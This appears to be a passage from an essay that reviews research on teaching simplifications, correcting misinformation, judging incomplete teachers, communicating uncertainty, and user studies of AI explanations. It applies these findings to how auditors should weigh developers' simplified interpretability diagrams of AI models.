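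Carrigan objected to the word "lie". He wrote that approximations aren't attempts to deceive, and that members of the public who already distrust science will hear the word and think that scientists deceive them. Kastens (2011) replied in *But should we call them "lies"?* that dictionaries define a lie either as any intentionally false statement or only as one made to deceive. The phrase fits the first definition but fits the second poorly.

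Kastens kept the word because it had changed her teaching. When an eighth-grade class asked her what "velocity" meant in a question about a stream, she wrote on the board that velocity means speed. She knew at the time that this was wrong, because velocity includes direction, but also that it was no time for a lesson on vectors. She later realized she could have used "speed" in the question and defined nothing. Carrigan suggested saying that velocity is *like* speed. Developers, too, can often choose a simple wording that is true. "One route to the answer runs through Texas" is about as short as "the model finds Texas first", and it is still true when the model also has a direct connection to the answer.

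Glenn Dolphin, another reader, would tell students outright that scientific models are simplified, useful and wrong. In Dolphin's view, the students then haven't been lied to, "because they are in on it". Dolphin would also discuss what the model is for, how well it does that job, and which oddities come from the simplification. Those questions are the useful part for an overseer, because saying that a model is simplified is only a general disclosure.

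In a 2013 essay in *Science*, which Kastens quotes, Ravit Duncan and Ann Rivet defended deliberately teaching some inaccurate ideas as stepping stones. They called it "counterproductive" to keep such ideas out of school standards, but said the standards should explain why each one is useful. Theirs is the only argument here that appeals to research on how students learn, and that research is about understanding. Walsh and Currie argue from principle, and Carrigan and Kastens argue from their own classrooms.

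### Does learning the Bohr atom get in the way?

Physics teachers have argued for decades about whether one particular simplification can be unlearned. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom circles the nucleus at one of several fixed distances. The energy of each level, numbered n, is:

E = −13.6/n² electronvolts

In Niels Bohr's model of hydrogen, the lowest energy level is −13.6 electronvolts and the next is −3.4. Erwin Schrödinger's 1926 model gives the same energies but replaces the orbits with a cloud of probability. In Bohr's model, an electron at the lowest level is always 0.053 nanometres from the nucleus. In Schrödinger's, that is only the most likely distance, and the electron has about a two in three chance of being found farther out. Bohr's model is reliable for hydrogen's energy levels but wrong about where the electron is.

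Helmut Fischler and Michael Lichtfeldt argued in 1992 that schools should avoid Bohr's model because it keeps students from learning the better one. They compared 11 German courses that left it out with 14 standard courses. Asked why atoms are stable, 68 percent of students in the courses without Bohr's model gave an answer based on quantum theory's uncertainty principle, compared with 7 percent in the standard courses. McKagan, Perkins and Wieman (2007), in *Why we should teach the Bohr model and how to teach it*, object that Fischler and Lichtfeldt never described the standard courses. Some other difference between the courses could therefore have produced the gap.

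McKagan and colleagues studied engineering students at the University of Colorado. Over four semesters, the final exam asked students to describe a hydrogen atom and to draw a diagram showing how to think about the electron's distance from the nucleus. The question didn't mention models, but the students had to choose one to answer it. After two disappointing semesters, the teachers changed the course to relate Schrödinger's model to the earlier ones and show why it was better.

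| Semester | Students | Used Schrödinger's model | Used only Bohr's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2005 | 179 | 72% | 23% |
| Spring 2006 | 175 | 60% | 29% |
| Autumn 2006 and spring 2007, after the change | 90 and 147 | 76–80% | 13–16% |

The first semester's 72 percent is probably too high, because a follow-up question on that exam hinted at Schrödinger's model. A different instructor taught the last two semesters, which could also have affected the results. However, students in all four semesters did equally well on 23 shared multiple-choice questions.

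McKagan and colleagues' study shows that most students can get past Bohr's model, but not how many more would have done so if they hadn't been taught it. The researchers wanted to compare their course with one that left Bohr out, but couldn't persuade any colleague to teach it. Their evidence is therefore too weak to support their conclusion that the model is no obstacle. About one student in seven still used only Bohr's model after a course designed to move them on. In two earlier studies that also contrasted the models, 77 percent of German school students and 99 percent of Greek trainee and serving teachers drew a quantum atom at the end.

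The failure in the first two semesters may be the more useful result for developers. About five weeks of other material separated the early models from Schrödinger's, and McKagan and colleagues suspect that many students saw no connection between them. A developer who hands over a diagram in March and a separate correction in April repeats that separation. Putting the old and new diagrams side by side, and asking what each predicts when someone suppresses the Texas features, would be closer to the version of the course that worked.

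Unlearning a simplification didn't require forgetting it, either. Practising physicists still use Bohr's model for simple problems, and McKagan and colleagues were happy for students to use several models if they knew the limits of each. Learning those limits was harder. Most students could describe the models but struggled to explain why each improved on the one before. An overseer could likewise memorise a corrected diagram without getting better at judging the next one.

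### When corrected information keeps its influence

Students in those courses had months to replace one account with another, but psychologists have also studied the effects of short corrections. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert told participants that volatile materials stored carelessly in a closet had caused a warehouse fire, and later that the closet had been empty. Participants remembered the correction but still used the materials to explain details of the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It concerns false statements, so it is more relevant to distortions in an explanation than to omissions.

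*Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022) reviews two explanations of the effect, which may both be right. One is that withdrawing a claim leaves a gap in a person's account of events, and people prefer a complete account that is partly false to an accurate one with a gap. The other is that people remember both the claim and its correction, but can recall the claim alone. If the first is right, a correction should supply something to fill the gap. The second suggests reminding people of the correction when they are about to use the claim.

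In 2010, psychologists at the University of Western Australia tested whether a warning beforehand would help. They gave 125 students a story about a minibus crash in 14 short messages. The fourth message said the passengers were elderly, and for four of the five groups the eleventh said they were not. After a 15-minute break, the students answered questions such as why it had been hard to get people out of the bus. The researchers counted the answers that relied on the passengers being elderly, up to 20.

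| What each group of 25 received | Average number of answers relying on the false claim |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5.06 |
| Correction only | 4.04 |
| General warning, then correction | 3.36 |
| Specific warning, then correction | 2.12 |
| Correction with a replacement (the passengers were college hockey players) | 2.22 |

The correction alone made no statistically reliable difference. Adding the general warning that people sometimes release "facts" without double-checking them made a reliable difference only among students who remembered the correction. The specific warning and the replacement each cut reliance by more than half compared with no correction. Combining the two in a second experiment brought the average down to 1.04, but 17 of 42 students still relied on the false claim at least once.

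The warning in this experiment was "specific" in that it described the continued influence effect in detail, with examples, but it didn't identify the claim that would turn out to be false. It was closer to telling an auditor how people misread attribution graphs than to listing the connections missing from a particular graph.

Psychologists at Southampton and Portsmouth tested something closer to such a list in 2017. They gave participants some false details about an event they had witnessed, then told one group only that misinformation was present and another which test questions it affected. Only the second warning eliminated the effect of the misinformation. This is encouraging for specific disclosure, with the large reservation that participants could fall back on their own memory of the event, whereas most overseers have seen the network only through the diagram.

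Newer studies disagree about whether it is better to intervene before or after people encounter a false claim. Buczel, Siwiak and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 337 people in *How do forewarnings and post-warnings affect misinformation reliance*. A warning before the false claim reduced reliance on it, while warnings after the claim made little difference. But *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* reports that refuting a claim afterwards worked better than preparing people for it, and *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* reports that later warnings helped eyewitnesses. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the tasks and interventions, since reasoning about a story differs from recalling something one saw, and a full refutation gives people more information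 than a warning.

The protection also wears off. In the 2024 experiments, reliance on the false claim rose again over the next seven days, although participants still remembered the correction. Buczel, Siwiak and colleagues (2025), in *Do the protective effects last*, then tried stronger treatments on 441 people, combining a replacement explanation with either a warning or practice in resisting misinformation. These worked better at first, but reliance increased again within a week, though the evidence was mixed for the combination with practice. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, a study of 612 people, puts more weight on forgetting. A month after the correction, people's beliefs correlated strongly (0.82) with their memory of which items were false.

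The seven-day results suggest that keeping a correction in the file may not be enough. This helps an auditor who forgets the correction, but people can also remember a correction and still fail to apply it. Printing the correction on the diagram would let auditors see it each time they look at the diagram.

Warnings can also do harm. Szpitalak and Polczyk investigated the "tainted truth" effect in *Warning against warnings*. In this effect, people who receive a warning but no false information remember the original material less well. A blanket caveat on a diagram could similarly lead an overseer to doubt its sound parts as well as its weak ones.

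It may also matter who makes the correction. Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues prepared some participants to resist misinformation, then varied whether the source of the correction was expert, trustworthy or both. Preparation reduced reliance on the false claim when the source was both expert and trustworthy. For participants without preparation, the source made no difference. A developer correcting its own diagram is expert, but the correction may itself make the auditor doubt the developer's honesty. The auditor might therefore be more likely to accept the same correction from an independent researcher.

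Most of these experiments used invented stories in which participants had no stake, and none measured trust in whoever supplied the false claim. Corrections may be less effective outside the laboratory. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a 2024 review, cites an estimate that debunking is 60 percent less effective against real misinformation than against the invented kind. Auditors have notes, colleagues and time to ask questions, which the participants lacked, but a company that has already approved a model based on a diagram has a motive to keep believing the diagram.

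The advice with the most support is to replace a false explanation instead of just withdrawing it, and *Changing beliefs or changing behavior*, a 2025 review, also recommends this. This is easy for the Dallas diagram. A developer can explain that one route runs through Texas and another goes straight to Austin, instead of saying only that the model doesn't work solely through Texas. But nobody has a replacement explanation for why the model refused the scrambled request for password-stealing software. A developer who had given a neat but wrong reason for that refusal could only retract it and point to the error nodes, and people are most likely to ignore this kind of correction even after they hear and remember it.

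## Experiments in which an omission or an overstatement comes to light

The misinformation experiments tested whether people kept using a false claim, but did not measure what people thought of whoever had made it. Other experiments have measured how people judge an explainer who left something out or overstated it. Psychologists have studied judgments of teachers who show a learner only part of what a toy can do, and other researchers have studied judgments of officials whose estimates turned out to be too optimistic. None of these experiments involved AI models, and most used invented situations.

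### Teachers who show one function out of four

In *Sins of omission*, Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014) asked six- and seven-year-olds to rate a puppet that taught another puppet about a toy. The teacher always demonstrated the same single function. Some of the children already knew that the toy had only that function, while others knew that it had three more. The children who knew about the extra functions rated the teacher about 1.1 standard deviations lower, which is a large difference for a psychology experiment.

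In a second experiment, six-year-olds who had seen a teacher leave out some of a toy's functions explored that teacher's next toy more widely than children who had seen a complete lesson, though they still learned from the teacher. An auditor who discovers an omission could respond in the same way, by accepting the developer's next diagram but running more tests on it. The loss of trust would then lead to extra work, which would be worthwhile if the next diagram also had gaps.

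The teacher in these experiments never says anything false, but the lesson misleads because listeners routinely assume that a speaker is giving them enough information (*The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, 2026). If a teacher who knows a toy well shows one function, a learner concludes that there is only one. The loan diagram misleads in the same way when it shows three influences on a decision and leaves out the applicant's district.

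In *Order Matters* (2018), Gweon and Asaba studied when children start to notice such omissions. Each child watched videos of two puppet teachers. One showed a toy's only function, and the other showed one of another toy's four functions. Both teachers began by saying they knew all about their toy. The children rated how helpful each teacher had been on a scale from 0 to 20.

| Children | Teacher they saw first | Average rating of the complete teacher | Average rating of the incomplete teacher |
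|---|---|---|---|
| 28 aged six and seven | Half saw each one first | 15.3 | 8.3 |
| 16 aged five | Complete | 16.3 | 10.3 |
| 16 aged four | Complete | 17.6 | 11.6 |
| 16 aged five | Incomplete | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| 16 aged four | Incomplete | 16.8 | 15.0 |

The older children marked down the incomplete teacher whichever teacher they saw first. The younger children did so only if they had already seen a complete lesson. First seeing a teacher name familiar objects correctly didn't help another 18 younger children. But when 32 four-year-olds watched both toy teachers before judging either, 23 chose the complete one as better. Gweon and Asaba suggest that young children can notice an omission but have trouble imagining what the teacher could have done instead.

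Adults can easily imagine a fuller lesson about a toy, but a fuller explanation of a neural network is harder to imagine. A board member who has only seen one-page diagrams may be in much the same position as the four-year-olds. Showing the board a pruned graph with hundreds of nodes, even once, would give its members something to compare the next diagram with. It would probably also make them more critical of that diagram, which may be why a developer would hesitate to show them the graph.

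Of the 22 older children who explained their ratings, 17 mentioned how many functions the puppet teacher had shown or how complete the lesson was. Almost no child at any age said that the teacher had lied or was mean. The children thought the puppet had taught badly but apparently drew no conclusion about its character.

### What the explainer knew, and what was worth knowing

Adults judge an omission partly by whether the explainer could have avoided it. In *Not by number alone* (2015), Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues showed 1,024 online participants, including Americans, cartoons in which one character discovers some or all of a gadget's four functions and then teaches another character how it works. The gadget could tell the time, report the weather, say hello and beep. A separate group had ranked the time and the weather as much more useful than the other two. The 15 versions of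 the story varied in what the teacher knew and showed, and participants rated the teacher's ability on a seven-point scale.

Each extra function the teacher showed raised the rating by about 1.1 points, and each extra function the teacher knew lowered it by about 0.3, because a teacher who knew more but showed the same number had left more out. A teacher who knew all four functions and showed only two got a better rating for showing the more useful ones, the time and the weather, than for showing the beep and the greeting. When the teacher knew only two functions and showed both, it made no difference which two they were.

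Participants rated the teacher twice and answered questions about the teacher's knowledge and intentions in between. Their second rating was on average 0.77 points higher for a teacher who had known one function and shown it, but only 0.12 points lower for a teacher who had known all four and shown one. An inquiry into what a developer knew could likewise raise or lower an auditor's opinion of the developer.

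Bass and colleagues explain these judgements with a model in two steps. The first step describes how a teacher chooses what to show:

p(d | f, α) ∝ e^(αU(d) − C(d))

Here f is the set of functions the teacher knows, d is the set the teacher shows, and ∝ means "is proportional to". C(d) is the effort of teaching, at one unit per demonstration. U(d) is the benefit to the learner, the sum of the values of the functions shown. The teacher's quality, α, sets how much the learner's benefit counts. When α is 0, the teacher considers only effort and tends to show little. As α rises, the teacher becomes more likely to show whatever is most useful.

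In the second step, an observer works backwards from the lesson to the teacher, using Bayes' rule:

p(α | f, d) ∝ p(d | f, α) × p(α)

The observer starts with some opinion of the teacher's quality, p(α), and multiplies it by how likely a teacher of that quality would have been to give this lesson.

In an example with invented numbers, a teacher is either careful (α = 1) or indifferent (α = 0), and the observer thinks the two are equally likely. A gadget has a useful function worth 3 to the learner and a minor one worth 1. Each costs 1 to demonstrate, and the teacher may also show nothing. If a careful teacher knows both functions, showing nothing and showing only the minor function each have a weight of e⁰ = 1, while showing only the useful function and showing both each have a weight of e² ≈ 7.39. Dividing each of the four weights by their total gives the probability of that choice.

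| Teacher knew | Teacher showed | Probability if careful | Probability if indifferent | Observer's new belief that the teacher is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Both | Useful one | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Both | Minor one | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Minor one | Minor one | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

In the last two rows, the learner sees the same demonstration. The observer's opinion of the teacher differs only because one teacher knew about the useful function and the other didn't.

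The researchers fitted two parameters to the ratings, the cost of a demonstration and the difference in value between the functions. With these, the model accounted for 96 percent of the variation in average ratings across the 15 stories. The fit is impressive, but the researchers had excluded 462 people under rules set in advance, based on questions about what the teacher had discovered and taught. The remaining participants therefore knew what the teacher knew, whereas an auditor usually has to guess what the explainer knows.

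Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon (2017), in *Didn't know, or didn't show?*, found similar leniency in 24 preschoolers, who all first saw a teacher show every function. On a scale from 0 to 20, the children gave an average of 11.5 to a teacher who knew one minor function and showed it, and 7.8 to one who knew four and showed only that one. A teacher who knew four and showed two minor functions got 11.9, and one who instead showed two valuable functions, which played children's songs, got 12.1. The children's ratings therefore depended on how many functions the teacher omitted, but not on how important those functions were.

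The result for preschoolers is fragile. In *The effects of information utility and teachers' knowledge*, Bass, Bonawitz and colleagues (2022) report a failed attempt to replicate it with another 24 preschoolers. A group of 24 seven- and eight-year-olds did distinguish between teachers by both how much they showed and how valuable it was. The children who mentioned the teacher's knowledge unprompted were better at taking it into account. The ratings of 1,168 adults in the same paper also fitted the model, and overseers are more like those adults than like preschoolers.

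If auditors reason this way, they should be lenient about the contents of an error node, which nobody can read, and much less lenient about the direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", which was in the researchers' own graph. But this leniency also rewards developers for not looking. A developer who never compares applicants from different districts can truthfully say they didn't know the district mattered. The 2015 paper notes that people might blame someone separately for their ignorance, but its model includes no such penalty.

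Omitting something can also be good teaching. Gweon, Shafto and Schulz, in *Development of Children's Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching* (2018), point out that information a beginner needs may waste the time of someone who already knows the subject. Bass and colleagues describe an experiment with a toy on which only three of 20 buttons worked. Children preferred a teacher who pressed only those three, provided that the learner already expected most of the buttons to do nothing. Similarly, a diagram that doesn't mention that attribution graphs never explain attention can be a fair summary for a technical auditor who already knows this, but it could seriously mislead a board member who doesn't.

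### Putting numbers on a discovery

None of the teachers warned the learner that the lesson was incomplete. Bayes' rule can account for a warning, because a warning changes how surprising a later discovery is. In the following calculation, trust means the auditor's estimate of the probability that the developer is honest. Trust starts at 0.80, and the auditor then discovers a material omission. All the numbers are illustrative assumptions.

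| What the developer said beforehand | Probability of this discovery if honest | Probability if dishonest | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the omission | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Only minor details are missing | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

For the developer who said nothing, the probability of being honest and this discovery occurring is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The probability of being dishonest and this discovery occurring is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. The new level of trust is 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.12), or 0.57.

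How much trust should change depends on how likely the auditor is to find the omission if the developer is honest, compared with if it is dishonest. When the developer has named the omission, the auditor is almost certain to find it either way, so finding it reveals hardly anything about the developer's honesty. The auditor is three times as likely to find an undisclosed omission if the developer is dishonest. If the developer promised that only minor details were missing, a material omission is four times as likely to be found when the developer is dishonest, so the developer loses more trust than if it had said nothing. If no developer could have known about the gap, the two probabilities are equal and trust should stay at 0.80, which matches the leniency that Bass and colleagues observed.

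The table has no row for the bare statement "this diagram is incomplete", because its effect depends on how the auditor reads it. If the auditor thinks it allows for any omission, they will react roughly as if the developer had named the omission. If they think it means that only a few details are missing, they will feel misled, as if the developer had promised that.

An auditor who works with the same developer for years may make several such discoveries. If the auditor finds a second undisclosed omission, independent of the first, trust falls from 0.57 to 0.31, and a third lowers it to 0.13.

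When the auditor looks and finds nothing, trust should rise. Under the same assumptions as for the silent developer, it goes from 0.80 to 0.64 ÷ 0.72, or 0.89. The auditor's trust has a 28 percent chance of ending at 0.57 and a 72 percent chance of ending at 0.89, which averages 0.80. If the auditor reasons this way, a policy of silence does not change trust on average, but makes it vary much more. A developer gains from silence only if the auditor underestimates how often explanations omit something important, or never looks.

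### Vaccine estimates that turned out too high

Real people don't calculate like this, but experiments on public messages suggest that warnings do reduce the loss of trust. In November 2020, before the effectiveness of the COVID-19 vaccines was widely known, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Half read that the vaccine was 60 percent effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The others read that it was between 50 and 70 percent effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that the government might be able to lift restrictions. Both groups then imagined that, a week later, the best available research put the figure nearer to 40 percent.

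After the announcement, the two groups trusted the government's representative equally. After the contrary news, both trusted the representative less, but the group that had read the confident version lost more trust and ended up 0.34 standard deviations below the other group. If trust follows a bell curve, a random person from the group that heard about the uncertainty would then report more trust than a random person from the other group about 60 percent of the time. Disclosing the uncertainty had a modest benefit and did not measurably reduce trust before the contrary news.

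The cautious announcement was also wrong, because 40 percent lies outside its range of 50 to 70 percent, but something in it still protected trust in the speaker. It may have been the admission that "there might be some things we don't know yet", which would suggest that general caveats help. But the two announcements differed in several ways, including how firmly they promised an end to restrictions. Batteux and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the range, the explanation and the softer wording.

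After reading the contrary news, the two groups differed reliably in their trust in the speaker, but only marginally in their intention to get vaccinated. Batteux and colleagues had found something similar among investors, who trusted a forecaster less after an overconfident forecast failed but didn't withdraw their money. An auditor might likewise think less of a developer for overstating what a diagram showed, but still approve the model.

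Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* (2024), ran a cleaner test in December 2020 with 2,165 British adults. Some participants read only the manufacturer's best estimate of a vaccine's effectiveness, 90 percent. Others also read that the true figure was very likely between 83 and 97 percent, with or without an explanation of why nobody could be more exact. After some unrelated questions, both groups learned that the vaccine had turned out to be 83 percent effective, the bottom of the range. A parallel version tested the rate of serious side effects, with an estimate of 2 in 10,000, a range of 1 to 6, and a final figure of 6.

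| Information about effectiveness | The update was about as expected | The vaccine was a little less effective than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 11% | 80% |
| Estimate and range | 30% | 59% |
| Estimate, range and explanation | 32% | 57% |

After the bad news about effectiveness, participants who had seen a range were also more willing to have the vaccine than those who had seen only the estimate. The difference was smaller after bad news about side effects and fell just short of statistical significance. Seeing a range did little to stop opinions of the vaccine's safety or effectiveness from falling.

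The figures in the table are less encouraging for disclosure than they first appear. The update fell within the range that participants had read minutes earlier, yet most still found it worse than expected. They seem to have remembered the 90 percent and paid less attention to the range around it. An auditor who receives a clear diagram with a list of omissions underneath may likewise remember the diagram and pay less attention to the list. Stedtnitz and colleagues didn't measure trust in the manufacturer, so their experiment supports the idea that warnings make bad news less surprising, but doesn't directly show that warnings protect trust in whoever gives them.

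Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, ran five survey experiments on pandemic projections with more than 6,000 Americans. Messages that played down uncertainty could raise support for science-based policy in the short term, but if the projections later changed, this gain could shrink or trust in science could even fall. Lab News' *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* reports that alarming messages that emphasized the worst projections and ignored uncertainty raised support for using models to guide policy by 21 percent, mainly among people who knew less about science.

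This result is the most worrying one for anyone who gives diagrams to a non-technical board. An overconfident explanation may work best on the people least able to check it, and the harm comes later, when the projection or the diagram turns out to be wrong. A developer who needs approval this month has a motive to overstate despite that later harm.

Stedtnitz and colleagues note that Kreps and Kriner's participants reacted badly when told that an outcome was worse than an earlier estimate, but that the experiment didn't test whether giving a range around that estimate would have helped. *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes immediate frustration in Irish news and social media when scientific statements were inconsistent. Many articles tempered this frustration by explaining that scientific knowledge is always provisional. Because the study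 analysed what people published, it couldn't show whether those articles changed anyone's trust.

### The immediate cost of admitting uncertainty

In the vaccine experiments, saying at the outset that an estimate was uncertain had little or no negative effect. Stedtnitz and colleagues' experiment had one exception: a range for side effects, given with an explanation that mentioned they might appear later, lowered the vaccine's perceived safety by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale.

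Other studies have found more harm from communicating uncertainty. Kreps and Kriner found that emphasising the uncertainty in projections can erode trust in some contexts. In an earlier study that Batteux and colleagues cite, people read about a vaccine for an invented pandemic. Those who learned that officials were unsure of its effectiveness trusted the officials less and were less willing to have it. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an international study of a 2025 change to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's vaccine communication. The study found that even subtle changes in wording could affect how people saw both vaccines and the authorities.

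Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the uncertainty was expressed. In their review of earlier work, Stedtnitz and colleagues report that describing uncertainty in words reduces trust in a statistic and its source, but giving a numerical range does not. They suggest that a range reassures people because it implies that the speaker has the uncertainty under control. People also react worst when uncertainty comes from disagreement among experts, and best when it comes from technical limits of the data.

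That reassurance is a problem for schematic explanations. The vaccine studies suggest that a caveat with a precise figure, such as the loan diagram's 83 percent, would reduce trust only slightly, even though it can mislead. "We don't know whether the omitted factors matter for some applicants" would be less misleading, but it is the kind of verbal admission that reduces trust. The caveat format that best preserves an auditor's trust may therefore also be the least effective at correcting that trust.

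An immediate loss of trust is also less harmful in an audit than in a vaccination campaign. A warning does damage if it scares people off an effective vaccine, but it is useful if it makes an auditor hesitate to approve a model on the basis of a weak diagram.

### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

When an undisclosed omission comes to light, which response from the developer works seems to depend on why the auditor thinks the omission happened. Fuoli and colleagues describe the usual distinction between violations of competence, which come from a lack of skill, and violations of integrity, which are deliberate abuses of trust for personal gain.

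Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, compared apologies with denials in two experiments. Participants watched a recorded interview with a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in a previous job, either through ignorance of the tax rules or on purpose. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation concerned competence, and a denial worked better when it concerned integrity. Trust also recovered better when an apology was followed by evidence of guilt, or a denial by evidence of innocence.

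Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers, explained in *Removing the shadow of suspicion* (Washington University in St. Louis) that people weigh a dishonest act more heavily than any later sign of repentance. An apology for dishonesty confirms that the person was dishonest, while an apology for a mistake mostly shows that the person has noticed it and may do better next time.

The advice to deny is a poor guide for a guilty developer. It holds on average across accusations that may be false, and people seem inclined to give the accused the benefit of the doubt. A developer whose own records contradict its denial has committed a second violation of integrity. An honest developer can best make a denial believable with its own records.

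Extending the earlier calculation, again with invented numbers, can separate the two kinds of failure. The initial trust of 0.80 now consists of a 0.60 probability that the developer is honest and careful and a 0.20 probability that they are honest but careless. The remaining 0.20 is the probability that they are dishonest. In this example, the chance of an undisclosed material omission is 0.10 for the careful developer, 0.50 for the careless one and 0.60 for the dishonest one.

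| Type of developer | Before the discovery | After the discovery | After records rule out dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and careful | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Honest but careless | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Dishonest | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0 |

The probability of honesty falls to 0.57, as before, but the probability that the developer is both honest and careful falls much further, from 0.60 to 0.21. If the records then show that nobody had noticed the missing node, the auditor can stop worrying about dishonesty. They still have good reason to think that the developer is careless, and to want a better procedure before accepting another diagram. (The last column adds up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.)

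Telling the auditor about an omission in advance largely removes the suspicion of dishonesty, but it doesn't excuse a poor choice of what to leave out. The children were judging that kind of choice when they rated the puppet lower without calling it a liar.

### From children, patients and voters to auditors

The teaching and vaccine experiments both indicate that people think less of an explainer when what they learn differs from what the explainer led them to expect, and that a warning can reduce that difference. They conflict on how people treat ignorance. Adults were lenient towards a teacher who didn't know about a function, but patients can lose confidence in a doctor who admits to being unsure. Participants in the teaching experiments could see that the teacher had never discovered the other functions, whereas a patient can't tell whether a doctor's uncertainty reflects the state of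 medicine or a gap in the doctor's training.

Batteux and colleagues speculate that people may take uncertainty as a sign of incompetence in a doctor and of honesty in a politician. A developer resembles both, as a technical expert with an interest in the outcome. Auditors who see the developer mainly as an expert might therefore react badly to frequent admissions of ignorance, while those who see it mainly as a company seeking approval might be reassured. Technical auditors are also better able than patients to recognise which gaps are common to the whole field.

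Unlike an auditor, the children already knew what the toy could do and watched somebody else receive an incomplete lesson. An auditor who approved a model based on the Dallas diagram was personally misled and is responsible for the decision. That could make them angrier than an onlooker, but it could also make them more forgiving, since treating the omission as serious means admitting that the approval was a mistake.

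Participants in the vaccine experiments had little reason to feel misled, because the vaccine was imaginary and the contrary news came within minutes. Batteux and colleagues point out that with a realistic delay, many people would forget the original claim and never notice the conflict. Auditors are less likely to forget, because the diagram and its caveat stay on file. These records should make an overstatement damage trust more, and also make it easier for a developer to prove that they gave a warning.

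Politics affected the American survey results in ways that may not apply to an audit. Kreps and Kriner found that criticism from Democratic politicians undermined trust in science more than criticism from Republicans. This may be because Democrats were generally more supportive of pandemic models, so their criticism was more surprising. If so, an overseer might take a correction more seriously from the developer's own researchers than from a competitor.

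AI systems that work as auditors differ even more from these participants. A person who has caught a developer leaving something out will usually remember it at the next audit, as the six-year-olds did with the next toy. An AI agent that starts each audit without a record of earlier ones will trust the developer as much as before, unless someone includes the past corrections in its files.

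## User studies of simplified explanations of AI systems

Computer scientists have run similar experiments with explanations of AI systems. They vary how accurate or detailed an explanation is, then measure whether people trust it, follow the system's advice or can predict what the system will do. These experiments are closer to an audit in subject matter than the toy and vaccine studies, but they usually end before participants learn what the explanation got wrong.

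### A music recommender explained four ways

Kulesza and colleagues, who supplied the terms soundness and completeness, built a system that recommended songs. It first searched about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose listening best matched a participant's favourite artists. Then 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness, voted on whether the participant would like a song.

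To lower soundness, the researchers explained a simpler model in place of the real one. They trained a single tree to imitate the votes of the hundred trees, and for the least sound version they used a tree with only one feature. An attribution graph also explains a substitute network in place of the real one, but on a much larger scale. To lower completeness, the researchers showed participants fewer of the 15 similar listeners and left out the system's confidence and a flow chart of the whole process.

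The 17 participants were aged 19 to 34 and had no background in computer science. Each saw one combination while listening to up to eight recommended songs.

| Soundness | Completeness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores for understanding, and the most trust |
| High | Low | Some of the worst scores for understanding |
| Medium | Medium | Most scores for understanding near the bottom |
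| Low | High | Second-best average understanding, but the three lowest trust ratings |

Participants who saw the one-feature explanations could tell that something was wrong, but not what kind of fault it was. One complained that the explanation kept going back to loudness and never mentioned energy or anything else. The researchers asked separately whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important, and across the study the two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. The group with the least sound explanations even rated them as slightly more accurate than complete, though the reverse was true. If auditors react similarly, they could doubt a diagram's coverage after finding one false label, or doubt its correct arrows after finding one missing connection.

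Every participant also assumed at some point that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had all received a full list of the features it used. One participant had read the list several times and still asked whether the computer took the lyrics into account. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) argues that researchers have worked on making explanations easier to understand but have neglected this error of inferring things that an explanation doesn't contain. So even if a developer accurately lists what a diagram covers, readers may assume it covers more.

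Each group had four or five people, so one unusual participant could have changed any of these comparisons. The researchers also did not later show participants how the simplified explanations differed from the real recommender. The participants' low ratings reflect suspicion, and the study can't show how trust would have changed if the researchers had confirmed it.

### Faithful highlights and random ones

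Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, ran an experiment with 286 valid participants. Each person judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, then judged the same tweets again with help from an AI system that was right 97, 76 or 3 percent of the time. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that had most influenced the system or words chosen at random.

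| Accuracy of the system | Trust with no explanation | With faithful highlights | With random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected these average ratings more than the explanations did, and no explanation raised them. Random highlights received lower ratings than faithful ones only for the system with 76 percent accuracy. That system made three or four mistakes in each set of tweets, which may have given people a reason to look at the highlights more closely. Few developers will show an overseer a diagram of a visibly failing model, so the overseer may have less reason to examine it closely.

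Participants' behaviour didn't match the trust they reported. Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often people abandoned a correct judgement to adopt the system's wrong one. With the most accurate system, they did so in 36 percent of possible cases when they saw faithful highlights, 17 percent with random highlights and 6 percent with no explanation. The group that saw no explanation reported the most trust but was misled least often. These percentages are uncertain, because the system made only about one mistake per participant and each group had roughly 30 people, but they are a reason to be careful with questionnaires. An auditor could sincerely report that a diagram hadn't increased their trust and still be more willing to sign off after seeing it.

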